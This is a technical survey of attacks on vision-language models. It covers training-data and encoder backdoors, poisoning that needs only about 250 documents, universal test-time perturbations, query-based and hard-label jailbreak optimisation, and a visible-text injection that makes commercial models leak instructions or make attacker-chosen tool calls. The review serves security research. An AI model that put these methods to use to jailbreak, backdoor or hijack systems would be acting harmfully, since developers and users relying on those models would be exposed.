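*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) introduces BadVision, which plants a backdoor in a vision encoder. Vision encoders are expensive to train, so developers share them widely, and a backdoor in one can spread to every VLM built on it. BadVision made VLMs describe something of the attacker's choosing in over 99 per cent of cases, and leading detection methods did not reliably find it. BackdoorVLM measured a success rate of only 52.7 per cent for BadVision on a similar goal, but it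 used the same image trigger for every attack, whereas Liu and Zhang optimise theirs. So the lower figure probably reflects a weaker version of the attack.

### The BackdoorVLM benchmark

These studies use different models, triggers and levels of access, so their success rates are hard to compare. BackdoorVLM tests attacks under the same conditions. In its main experiment, the attacker can only add data, at a poisoning rate of about 1 per cent. The developer then trains the language model and projector while keeping the vision encoder frozen, which is common practice.

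The benchmark covers two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with 7 billion parameters. Three of its attacks put the trigger in the text, five put it in the image and four put it in both. The table lists the benchmark's five target behaviours, with success rates for three representative triggers. The first number in each pair is for LLaVA and the second for Qwen.

| Target | What the model does when the trigger appears | Trigger in the question | Small patch on the image | Pattern blended over the image |
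|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | Refuses to answer | 100% / 100% | 0% / 5% | 97% / 64% |
| Malicious injection | Answers normally, then adds the attacker's text | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 94% / 30% |
| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests | 100% / 100% | 32% / 37% | 95% / 69% |
| Concept substitution | Replaces one concept with another | 73% / 78% | 17% / 20% | 70% / 36% |
| Perceptual hijack | Describes an image that the attacker chose | 98% / 99% | 1% / 3% | 94% / 72% |

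Text triggers worked almost every time, except for concept substitution. Small patches mostly failed. With the patch, LLaVA complied with 32 per cent of harmful requests, only slightly more than the 26 per cent it complied with without the patch. Triggers that cover a large area did much better, and ImgTrojan, which uses a whole image as the trigger, succeeded between 79 and 100 per cent of the time on the targets where BackdoorVLM tested it. Shadowcast scored zero, but it was designed to swap similar concepts and the benchmark tested swaps between unrelated ones.

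The small patch failed at 1 per cent, but at 5 per cent, or about 1,000 examples, it caused refusals 99 per cent of the time and jailbreaks 97 per cent of the time with the encoder still frozen. Training every part of the model raised the patch's success at perceptual hijack from 60 to 98 per cent. Freezing the encoder makes some image backdoors harder to plant, but falls well short of preventing them.

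When an attack used triggers in both the image and the question, the model learned to rely mainly on the text. After training with VL-Trojan's paired triggers, for example, both models refused every time the text trigger appeared alone and never when the image trigger appeared alone. In Liang and colleagues' own experiments, by contrast, the optimised patch contributed most to the attack's success. This may be because Liang and colleagues kept OpenFlamingo's language model frozen, while BackdoorVLM trained the language model, which made it easier to attach new behaviour to a word.

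The attacks seemed to do little harm to the models' performance. LLaVA's score on answering questions about images fell from 76.7 before fine-tuning to about 75.2 after it, and Qwen's fell from 83.1 to about 81.7. But BackdoorVLM compares the poisoned models with the original models rather than with models fine-tuned on the clean data alone, so the poison may not have caused the small drop. Captioning scores rose substantially, from 106 to about 126 for LLaVA, mostly because fine-tuning taught the models to write captions in the style that scores well on the test.

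In the jailbreak tests, the original LLaVA complied with 35.6 per cent of the harmful requests. After poisoning with a text trigger, it complied with none of them when the trigger was absent and nearly all when it was present. A safety evaluation without the trigger would have made the backdoored model look much safer than the original.

### Backdoors whose target the attacker chooses later

All the attacks described so far fix the chosen behaviour before training, so an attacker who later wants a different output has to poison the model again. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit for image captions.

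Each poisoned training image had a small picture pasted into its top left corner and its caption replaced with a description of that picture. The small pictures varied, so the model could not memorise one trigger and one output. Instead, it learned the general rule of describing whatever appears in the corner and ignoring the rest. After training, the attacker can pick any caption, find or generate a picture that fits it, and paste that picture into the corner of a new image.

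A pasted picture is easy to see, so Lin and colleagues also made a hidden version. Using a public vision encoder, they computed a faint perturbation to the corner that gives the image nearly the same vectors as pasting in the picture would. This method uses the feature loss of a white-box attack against a model already trained to act on what appears in that corner.

With captions not used in the poisoning, the visible trigger worked 92 per cent of the time on LLaVA-1.6 and the hidden trigger 86 per cent, with changes limited to 16/255. TrojVLM and MTAttack, which fix their targets in advance, worked at least 97 per cent of the time on targets from training but never on new ones. The hidden trigger also survived defences that flip or shrink the image, though these completely disabled an ordinary patch backdoor.

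The hidden trigger's 86 per cent success rate is better evidence of a backdoor than the visible trigger's 92 per cent. A clean LLaVA produced the attacker's caption for 43 per cent of images with a visible picture in the corner, since a captioning model can reasonably describe a picture it is shown. With the hidden trigger, the clean model produced that caption less than 2 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues say their attacker needs only a public surrogate encoder to make hidden triggers. But LLaVA's frozen encoder is public, so the surrogate can be an exact copy. Hidden triggers might work less well on a closed model with its own encoder, although the visible trigger needs no encoder.

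### Backdoors that pass from text to images

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, describe "backdoor infection", in which a backdoor spreads between the inputs of a single model rather than from one model to another, as BadVision's can. Someone has already planted a backdoor with a text trigger, and the attacker finds an image that activates it even though the question doesn't contain the trigger.

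This is possible because most language models in VLMs process image vectors and word vectors the same way. If a trigger word has the vector t, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the encoder and projector turn one patch of the image x + δ into roughly t. The language model then receives the trigger's vector without anyone typing the word. Bailey and colleagues had earlier failed to imitate a whole written instruction this way, but imitating a single trigger requires matching only one vector.

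The search needs gradients only from the encoder and projector. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, this cut the computation per step about 22-fold compared with an attack through the whole model. Wang and colleagues tested the method on eight backdoored models, allowing 500 steps for each of 100 photographs. It found a working trigger for all 100 photographs on one model, 83 on another and 48 on a third. On two models it found only 4, and on the other three it found none.

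The attacker in this work knows both the model's weights and the original trigger, so this is a white-box attack that exploits an existing backdoor. The main lesson for developers is that searching users' questions for suspicious words won't necessarily stop a text backdoor. As a defence, Wang and colleagues suggest architectures that keep image and text vectors separate, but they have only preliminary results.

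### "Test-time backdoors" and the limits of the definition

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, claim to plant a backdoor without touching the training at all. Their method, AnyDoor, adds one universal perturbation to every image. If the user asks an ordinary question about such an image, the model should answer normally. If the question also contains a trigger word, the model should produce the attacker's sentence. Writing A(x) for the image with the perturbation and T(q) for the question with the trigger word, the aims are:

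- F(A(x), q) = F(x, q)
- F(A(x), T(q)) = the attacker's sentence

These look just like the two conditions of a backdoor, and Lu and colleagues argue that AnyDoor also shares a backdoor's most distinctive feature, which is that setting up the harm is separate from activating it. In their hypothetical example, an attacker sticks a transparent pattern onto a robot's camera, and the robot works normally until someone speaks the trigger word.

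AnyDoor resembles a backdoor from the victim's point of view, but as a threat model it belongs with white-box attacks. Lu and colleagues computed the perturbation with 500 steps of PGD on the target's own weights, without changing them. Cleaning the camera removes the perturbation, so the trigger word no longer has any effect, whereas a true backdoor stays in the model and affects every copy of it. The definition of a backdoor therefore needs a third requirement, that the trained weights link the trigger to the behaviour.

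The difference also affects which defences work. Inspecting all its training data does not protect a company from AnyDoor, but keeping its weights secret helps a good deal. Roughly the reverse is true for an ordinary backdoor.

AnyDoor also only partly met its first aim. On LLaVA-1.5, with pixel changes of up to 32/255, the trigger word produced the exact sentence for about half the questions in one standard test. A visible border six pixels wide raised this to almost 90 per cent. Without the trigger word, the model's answers scored roughly 50 to 80 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers, depending on the test and the type of perturbation. Some of the shortfall from 100 may be harmless rewording, but it suggests that the perturbation changed the answers to normal questions too.

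### Which routes lead into a closed model

The owner of a closed model decides how to train it, so an outsider can't set λ or add a loss the way TrojVLM does. But an outsider may still be able to influence the training data, because large models learn from billions of documents and images that their owners didn't create, and no one can review them all.

The best evidence on how much poisoned data an attacker would need to add comes from text models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

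The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If the required number of documents is constant, larger models are easier to poison, since their owners collect more data from more places.

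One person could easily plant 250 documents on the web. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of a typical training dataset. That is more than 1,600 times the share that was enough to backdoor their largest model.

It is not yet known whether the finding carries over to images, but experiments by Liang and colleagues offer a small hint that it might. They poisoned 116 examples in each of two datasets, one of about 23,000 examples and the other of about 72,000, and the attack succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time with both. This is weak evidence because there were only two datasets, they were for different tasks, and both are tiny compared with the data used to train a commercial model.

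A backdoor planted during initial training may also not survive into the released product, because companies then train their models further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive this further training, and they consider earlier results inconclusive. In a related experiment, they found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Producing gibberish is also a fairly simple behaviour to teach, and a subtler one might take more poisoned examples.

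Data filtering is another obstacle for poisoned image–text pairs. Many have captions that plainly don't fit the picture, such as VL-Trojan's bananas or Lin's descriptions of the corner, and a company that discards badly matched pairs would presumably remove a good share of these. Shadowcast's pairs would pass a human check, but an automatic filter built on a similar encoder might detect that the image's vectors fit some other caption better.

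Purchased datasets may be easier to poison. Zhong and colleagues designed BadSem to attack a company that combines datasets from several outside suppliers, any of which could be malicious. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than web data, and developers use them late in training, so a backdoor has less time to fade. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning examples, but note that researchers have studied how feasible this is much less than they have studied the feasibility of poisoning web data.

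The most direct evidence is for attacks through customer fine-tuning, where a company trains a private version of a closed model on examples that a customer uploads. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in GPT-3.5-turbo without access to its weights, including one that made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. As in their other experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data.

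This shows that keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent backdoors in a closed model, at least a text model from that period. The harm is limited because the backdoor exists only in that customer's version. A customer who deliberately uploads poisoned examples mostly gets a model that misbehaves on request, and could get much the same by openly fine-tuning it to misbehave. The more worrying case is a customer who collects examples from an untrustworthy source and then offers the resulting model to others. A service that accepts images would probably have the same weakness, but Souly and colleagues tested only text.

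Open components are the hardest route to assess from outside. A company that built its VLM on a poisoned public encoder could inherit the backdoor without any contact with the attacker. Qwen started from a public encoder, and some closed models may have done the same. Further training of the encoder, as in Qwen's case, might weaken a backdoor or leave it intact. An attacker would first have to get the poisoned encoder widely adopted, and most developers choose encoders from a few well-known laboratories. An attacker who tampered with one of those encoders would reach many models at once.

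## Query-based attacks: estimating a direction from the model's replies

A query-based attacker can send the model images and read its replies, but can't read its weights or influence its training. The attacker changes an image slightly, checks whether the reply moved closer to the attacker's goal, and uses the result to choose the next change. Score-based attacks measure this movement with probabilities that the model returns. Decision-based (or hard-label) attacks use only the final answer, which is a label from a classifier or text from a VLM.

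### Searching without a gradient

Researchers developed the main methods on image classifiers. The most direct is finite differences, which estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time. The attacker queries the model with a value raised by a small amount h, queries it again with the value lowered by h, and divides the difference in loss by 2h. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2017) applied this to Inception-v3, whose input images have 268,203 values. One full gradient would take 536,406 queries, or about three hours at 20 milliseconds each, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore estimates a few values' gradients at a time, updates those values immediately, and prioritizes the pixels that matter most. It worked about as well as a leading white-box attack.

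*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) introduced NES, a method that needs fewer queries than earlier targeted attacks on large classifiers, which had needed on the order of millions. NES changes every pixel value at once in a random direction, uses the model's replies to estimate the gradient, and feeds that estimate into PGD. It also produced the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial classifier that returned at most ten labels, with scores whose meaning Google did not explain.

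In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues use random search instead of estimating a gradient. They change a randomly placed square of the image by about as much as the budget allows, and keep the change only if the score improves. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, this took 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier method. It even beat some white-box attacks, because defences that obscure the gradient have no effect on an attack that doesn't use it.

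A decision-based attacker sees no score, and a small change to an ordinary photograph usually leaves its label the same. The exception is an image on the decision boundary, where the classifier is about to switch labels and a tiny change can tip it either way. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and walks along the boundary towards the original photograph. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, cut the number of queries significantly by also estimating the gradient's direction at the boundary. Following the description in *Back in Black* (2021), an untargeted attack goes roughly like this:

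1. Add random noise to the photograph until the label changes.
2. Find the boundary between the noisy image and the original by repeatedly halving the distance. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the starting distance.
3. Make many small random changes at the boundary and note which ones give the wrong label. On average, these point away from the correct label.
4. Step in that average direction, then return to step 2.

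### The two-point estimate and its noise

Most query attacks on VLMs use random directions, as NES does. Let f(x) be the loss at image x, and let g be its gradient. Let u be a random direction, with one random number for each of the image's d pixel values, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For a small h:

- f(x + hu) ≈ f(x) + h(g · u) + ½h²c
- f(x − hu) ≈ f(x) − h(g · u) + ½h²c

Here g · u is the slope of the loss along u, and c is its curvature along u. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels both f(x) and the curvature, and dividing by 2h leaves the slope:

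[f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)] / 2h ≈ g · u

Multiplying the slope by u gives the two-point estimate of the gradient, ĝ = (g · u)u. Its entry for pixel value i is uᵢ times the sum of all the products gⱼuⱼ. The terms for other pixel values average to zero because the random numbers are independent. The remaining term, gᵢuᵢ², averages to gᵢ, so the estimate is correct on average.

Any single estimate is very poor, however, because it can only point along u or directly away from it, and in high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. The average absolute cosine between the two is about √(2/(πd)), where 1 would mean perfect alignment. A 224-by-224 colour image has d = 150,528, which gives a cosine of about 0.002, or an angle of 89.9 degrees.

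An attacker can improve the estimate by averaging over n random directions, which raises the cosine to roughly √(n/(n + d)) once n is more than a few.

| Random directions averaged | Queries | Approximate cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.25 |
| 150,528 | 301,056 | 0.71 |

For the price of the last row, the attacker could have measured every pixel value separately and obtained the gradient almost exactly.

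An attacker who can send many queries can still use an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.002. A small step along the estimate lowers the loss by about 0.002 times as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. Around 500 such steps, or 1,000 queries, make about as much progress as one white-box step, as long as the loss is close to linear over that distance. Matching a white-box attack of 100 steps would therefore take roughly 100,000 queries.

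### ZO-SPSA on three open models

ZO-SPSA, which Guan and colleagues published in January 2026, is a good test of this arithmetic because it estimates the gradient for the whole image from a single random direction. SPSA stands for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, an older name for this kind of estimate. At each iteration, ZO-SPSA evaluates the loss at two points, then takes an ordinary PGD step using the sign of the estimated gradient.

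ZO-SPSA targeted InstructBLIP, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, all released in 2023 and each tested with a 13-billion-parameter language model. The attack could use up to 50,000 forward passes, which run the model without computing gradients. In the main test, people judged the models' answers to 100 new harmful instructions, with no limit on pixel changes. A second test compared ZO-SPSA with the white-box attack of Qi and colleagues.

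| Model | Main test: optimisation time | Main test: success rate | Second test: ZO-SPSA time | Second test: white-box time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 10.3 hours | 83% | 22 hours | 3 hours |
| LLaVA | 19.4 hours | 73% | 48 hours | 6 hours |
| MiniGPT-4 | 29.5 hours | 60% | 55 hours | 9 hours |

ZO-SPSA took about twice as long in the second test, and the paper does not explain why. The paper gives the budget as 50,000 forward passes in one place and 50,000 iterations in another. Each iteration needs two forward passes, so 50,000 iterations would take 100,000 passes, which might explain the difference.

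ZO-SPSA's images worked nearly as well as white-box ones. Averaged over the four categories of harmful request in the second test, ZO-SPSA succeeded against MiniGPT-4 60 per cent of the time with a pixel limit of 16/255, compared with 63 per cent for the white-box attack. With no pixel limit, the rates were 78 and 79 per cent. ZO-SPSA also used less memory because it never runs a backward pass. On LLaVA it needed 30 gigabytes, compared with 62 for the white-box attack.

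ZO-SPSA used 50,000 iterations to get these results, and the white-box attack used 5,000. This ratio of 10 is far smaller than the 500 that the cosine suggests. The most likely reason is that the white-box attack ran much longer than it needed to, given that Carlini and colleagues broke similar models in at most 500 steps.

The noise was visible during optimisation, as the loss fluctuated within a range instead of falling steadily. In one series of runs, apparently on MiniGPT-4, Guan and colleagues measured how often the model continued a prompt with toxic text after different numbers of iterations. The rate was 54 per cent after 10,000 iterations, 36 per cent after 30,000 and 47 per cent after 40,000, compared with about 35 per cent for an ordinary image. An attacker who stopped at 30,000 iterations would have used three times as many queries as one who stopped at 10,000, for a rate barely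 above that of an ordinary image. This series used a smaller h than the main experiments, which may have made the noise worse.

### Is the estimate "dimension-free"?

Guan and colleagues call their estimate a "dimension-free approximation" of the gradient. It takes two evaluations whatever the size of the image, where finite differences would take 301,056. Its accuracy still depends on dimension, because doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixel values, which halves the expected cosine.

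Every entry of the estimate combines the same measured slope with that pixel's own random number. Once ZO-SPSA takes the sign, its two forward passes therefore provide only a single bit, which determines whether to move along the random pattern or in the opposite direction. A white-box attacker gets 150,528 separate signs from one backward pass.

Experiments also suggest that dimension matters. In *Zer0-Jack*, Chen, Wang and Wei (2024) used the same kind of two-point estimate to make jailbreak images, but divided each 224-by-224 image into patches and updated one patch at a time. Patches of 32 by 32 pixels worked best. Larger patches did worse, which Chen et al. attribute to noisier estimates. Slightly smaller ones did a little worse, perhaps because each covered too little of the image.

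A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the expected cosine with that patch's own gradient rises to 0.014. But covering the image takes 49 patches and 98 queries. An attacker who used those 98 queries on random directions for the whole image and averaged the results would estimate the full gradient equally well. Less noise therefore probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, particularly as updating by patches also helped the white-box attack in the same study. On open models, Zer0-Jack succeeded on 95 per cent of harmful requests against MiniGPT-4, 90 per cent against LLaVA-1.5 and 88 per cent against INF-MLLM1, all within two percentage points of the white-box attack.

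### What ZO-SPSA would need from a paid service

ZO-SPSA's loss depends on the probability of the attacker's chosen sentences, which a text-only interface does not return. If an attacker compared the model's text replies to the two images in each pair instead, a model that always picks its most probable token would nearly always give the same reply to both, because the images are almost identical, and the estimated slope would then be zero. If the model samples tokens at random, as the three models did in these tests, the replies would differ, but mostly because of the sampling.

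Even where a service returns probabilities, the published value of h in ZO-SPSA, 0.0001, is too small for ordinary image files. These files normally store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, an h of 0.0001 changes a typical value by about a fortieth of one of those units, so rounding would make the two images in the pair identical. An attacker could choose a larger h, which would make the slope less accurate, but Guan and colleagues did not test this. They used only one commercial model, GPT-4o, and only to grade answers.

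The attack may also need more queries than the stated 50,000 passes suggest. It uses a batch size of 8. If this means that each pass scores eight of the attacker's sentences, a service would probably bill it as eight requests, for a total of 400,000. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) cites high query costs as its reason for using transfer-based attacks instead.

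Zer0-Jack shows that a score-based attack on a commercial VLM can be cheap when the interface provides suitable log probabilities, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4o. The attack raised GPT-4o's compliance with harmful requests to 69 per cent, at about 80 cents per request. It also used a jailbreak prompt written by other researchers. That prompt succeeded 30 per cent of the time without an image and 18 per cent with an ordinary one, so the optimised image accounts for much of the effect but not all of it. Without such a prompt, the attack needed far more iterations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Zer0-Jack can't directly attack a chat website or an interface that withholds probabilities, and suggest basing an attack on the generated text instead.

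### Pixel attacks that use only the returned text

The classifier methods don't carry over easily to free text. A boundary walk needs a clear test for which side of the boundary an image is on. An attacker can define one, such as whether the answer mentions a dog, but near the boundary a VLM that samples its words might mention the dog on one attempt and not on the next. Jailbreaks are harder because the attacker needs an image that already works to start the walk.

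Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, get around this by turning the model's answer into a score. Their attack, HardPatch, uses a separate text encoder to measure how similar the answer is to the one the attacker wants. This score can rise gradually as the wording changes, but it stays the same when the wording doesn't change.

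HardPatch divides the image into 49 patches and blanks out each in turn to see which one affects the answer most. It fills that patch with random noise, tries 200 small random changes to the noise, and averages the changes that brought the answer closer to the target. It repeats this step up to 100 times, then moves on to the next most sensitive patch, stopping at four patches. Concentrating on a few patches seems to help here too. When Ai and colleagues spread the noise over the whole image with the same budget of 16/255, the attack took about twice as many queries and worked less well.

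The main target answer was "Unknown". On four open models, similarity to this word rose from 0.37–0.52 with clean images to 0.80–0.88 with attacked ones. On commercial models, it averaged 0.759 for GPT-4V and 0.772 for Claude 3.5.

These are similarity scores, not success rates. HardPatch counts a targeted attack as finished at a similarity of 0.8, and the average result on both commercial models fell below that threshold. Ai and colleagues give no scores for clean images on those two models, so it is hard to tell how much difference the attack made. "Unknown" is also a convenient target, because a model might well give that answer when noise covers the most important parts of a picture. This objection applies less to the target "Bomb", on which the open models scored about as well, but there is no such result for the commercial models.

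The query count is even less clear. Ai and colleagues report about 150 queries per attack, and elsewhere between 100 and 300. But under the stated settings, ranking the patches takes 49 queries and a single step takes another 200, so the attack would pass 150 before finishing its first update. Running to the limit on all four patches would take around 80,000 queries. The paper also reports an average running time of 2.4 minutes and about 0.1 seconds per query, which would allow roughly 1,400 queries if the attack sent them one after another. Because the count is unreliable, HardPatch is only weak evidence that an attacker can optimise faint pixel changes against a commercial VLM from its text replies alone at a reasonable price.

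### Searching over visible text instead of pixels

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) gets much stronger results on commercial models with an attack that doesn't hide its changes. It adds one line of text to the top of a document image. When the user asks an ordinary question about the document, the line is meant to make the model begin its answer with text the attacker chose. The attacker wants the model either to reveal private information from its instructions or to call a software tool with exactly the attacker's settings.

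The search has the same structure as other query attacks but uses language models in place of a gradient. One model proposes 32 versions of the line, the attacker sends each to the target, and another model grades the replies from 1 to 10. A reply that calls the right tool with the wrong settings, for instance, gets partial credit. The best version becomes the starting point for the next round. The attack runs for at most 50 rounds, or 1,600 queries per image, and the attacker sees only the target's replies.

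| Model | Private information revealed | Exact tool call, without search | Exact tool call, with search | Median queries when the tool call succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 6% | 47% | 544 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 6% | 47% | 384 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 75% | 85% | 32 |

The figures without search come from attacks that reused wording from earlier successful attacks, and the query counts are the median number of rounds multiplied by 32. For Claude and GPT-5.5, the search raised success about eightfold, so the replies evidently contained enough information to guide it. This is good evidence that query attacks don't always need output probabilities.

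The results of attacks that reword a visible sentence don't show that ZO-SPSA works, because ZO-SPSA changes pixels instead. Rewording a sentence can change a VLM's whole reply, which gives the attacker a difference to score. Changing 150,528 pixel values by a tiny amount usually leaves the reply the same. The attacker model that rewords the sentence also proposes sensible candidates, whereas a random direction in pixel space is almost certain to be nearly useless.

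The two kinds of attack also suit different situations. A person who looks at the document may notice an odd line of text, and a pixel budget such as 16/255 does not describe added text. Chen and colleagues tried to make the text less conspicuous by lowering its contrast with the background. At the lowest contrast, where the text nearly matched the page, the tool-call attack failed every time on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but still worked 77 per cent of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

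## Output probabilities: why they matter and what closed models return

An attacker could use output probabilities to see whether a faint pixel change had helped even when the reply stayed the same, but the owners of closed-source models now withhold these probabilities for most of their strongest models.

### Four levels of output

An interface can return a score for every token in the vocabulary, the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens, the probability of only the token the model wrote, or only text.

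*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google guide for developers, gives an example of a model classifying a restaurant review. The model answers "Neutral" with a log probability of −0.0214, and the alternatives "Positive" and "Negative" have log probabilities of −4.8219 and −5.6293. These correspond to probabilities of 97.9, 0.8 and 0.4 per cent.

| What the interface returns | What the attacker sees in this example | What the attacker can measure |
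|---|---|---|
| Full scores | The three words above and every other token | Any possible next token |
| Top few log probabilities | Neutral 97.9%, Positive 0.8%, Negative 0.4% | Likely next tokens |
| Probability of the sampled token | Neutral 97.9% | How strongly the model favoured what it wrote |
| Text alone | Neutral | No probability, except by repeating the request |

Suppose the review were an image, and a perturbation raised the probability of "Positive" from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. An attacker who wants that answer would see the increase if the model returned its top few log probabilities. With only the sampled token's probability, the attacker would see just that "Neutral" had become slightly less likely, and with only the text, they would see no change.

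The sampled token's probability is more useful in an untargeted attack than in a targeted one. If the model gives the right answer in one word, that word's probability is what an untargeted attacker wants to reduce, and they can keep reducing it until the answer changes. The sampled token's probability doesn't help a targeted attacker in this way, because the model hasn't yet written the word they want.

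### Why the top few tokens rarely score a long text

Many attacks on VLMs need the probability of a whole text that the attacker chose in advance. For a text of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, an image x and a question q:

log P(text) = log P(t₁ | x, q) + log P(t₂ | x, q, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | x, q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each term assumes that the model has already written the attacker's earlier tokens. But an interface reports probabilities at positions in the reply the model actually generated. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, customers can get log probabilities for the tokens in the reply and for up to 20 likely tokens at each position.

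Suppose an attacker wants the model to describe a photograph of a bus as "A dog on a beach", but the model writes "The photo shows a red bus". The list for the first position may well include "A", which gives the attacker the first term of the sum. The list for the second position contains likely continuations of "The", so it does not show how likely "dog" would be after "A". The first term is also nearly useless, since a correct description such as "A red bus" begins with the same word.

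The attacker could read every term if the model wrote the chosen text in full, but by then the attack would already have succeeded. The model also rarely writes the full text by chance. If the text has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, it writes all of them about once in a million attempts.

Short answers avoid the problem. If an attacker asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture contains a dog, both words will probably be among the top 20. Jailbreaks can also be easier than the formula suggests. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins with harmful output tends to continue, so an attacker might need only the probability of the first word or two, if those words appear in the list.

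### Estimating a probability from text alone

An attacker who sees only text can still estimate a probability by sending the same image many times and counting how often the chosen answer appears. If the answer has probability p and the attacker collects n replies for each of two images, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is:

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical size of the random error. To detect a change of 0.001 at two standard errors, the attacker needs a standard error of 0.0005. With p near 0.5, the squared standard error is 0.5/n, which must equal 0.00000025, so the attacker needs two million requests for each image, or four million in total. Two requests would be enough if the interface returned the probability.

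| Change in probability near 0.5 | Replies needed for each image | Total replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

If an attacker has to estimate output probabilities by sampling replies, detecting a change that is ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples. This is a serious problem for attacks such as ZO-SPSA, which compare almost identical images.

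The attacker can, however, save money by accepting less certainty. A comparison at two standard errors, which takes two million replies for each image, points in the right direction about 98 per cent of the time. With 20,000 replies for each image, it still does so about 58 per cent of the time. If each wrong step merely cancels a right one, the attacker needs about six times as many comparisons, but each one costs a hundredth as much. Two million replies are therefore needed for a reliable measurement but not for progress. In practice, wrong steps probably do more than cancel right ones, because they fill the pixel budget with useless noise.

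Counting also fails for rare outputs. If a jailbreak succeeds once in ten million attempts, an attacker who collects a million replies will probably see no successes, and so cannot tell whether a small perturbation has doubled the chance.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return in late 2026

Whether OpenAI returns log probabilities depends on the model and its reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. According to *Using GPT-5.4*, OpenAI's guide to a model from early 2026, customers can request log probabilities only with reasoning turned off, which is the default for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Requests with any other setting produce an error. The original GPT-5 and its two smaller versions do not return log probabilities.

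Some GPT-6 models appear to still return log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers models up to GPT-6.1, tells developers to remove log probabilities from requests unless reasoning is off. Customers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so these models cannot return log probabilities. Customers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these three still return log probabilities with reasoning off, although OpenAI does not explicitly confirm this. GPT-6.1 Terra is particularly relevant here because OpenAI recommends it for visual tasks.

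Actual access may be narrower than the documented policy. In an undated OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several models with reasoning off. They could get the sampled token's probability, but requests for the top two or more tokens often caused a server error on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, while the same request still failed on its mini version. The errors look more like a fault than a policy.

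Turning reasoning off makes output probabilities both available and easier to use. When a model reasons first, the probability of its answer depends on its reasoning, which can vary between requests. The same image could therefore produce quite different probabilities each time, so a small difference in probability between two nearly identical images would be hard to detect even if the interface returned every score.

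Google introduced log probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers, in July 2025. Dong demonstrated them on Gemini 2.5 Flash with between 1 and 20 alternatives per token. A 2025 version of Google's *Content generation parameters* also described the feature, with a limit of five. A newer version of the page, whose sample code uses Gemini 3.5 Flash (released in May 2026), no longer has the section on log probabilities.

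A missing section does not prove that Google withdrew the feature, and Google's *GenerationConfig* still lists the relevant settings without stating which models accept them. The clearest evidence is a post on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, in which a customer reported that requests to previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day, then began to return an error saying that the model did not support log probabilities. This was probably in late February or early March 2026, because Google released the 3.1 Pro preview on 19 February and shut down the 3 Pro preview on 9 March.

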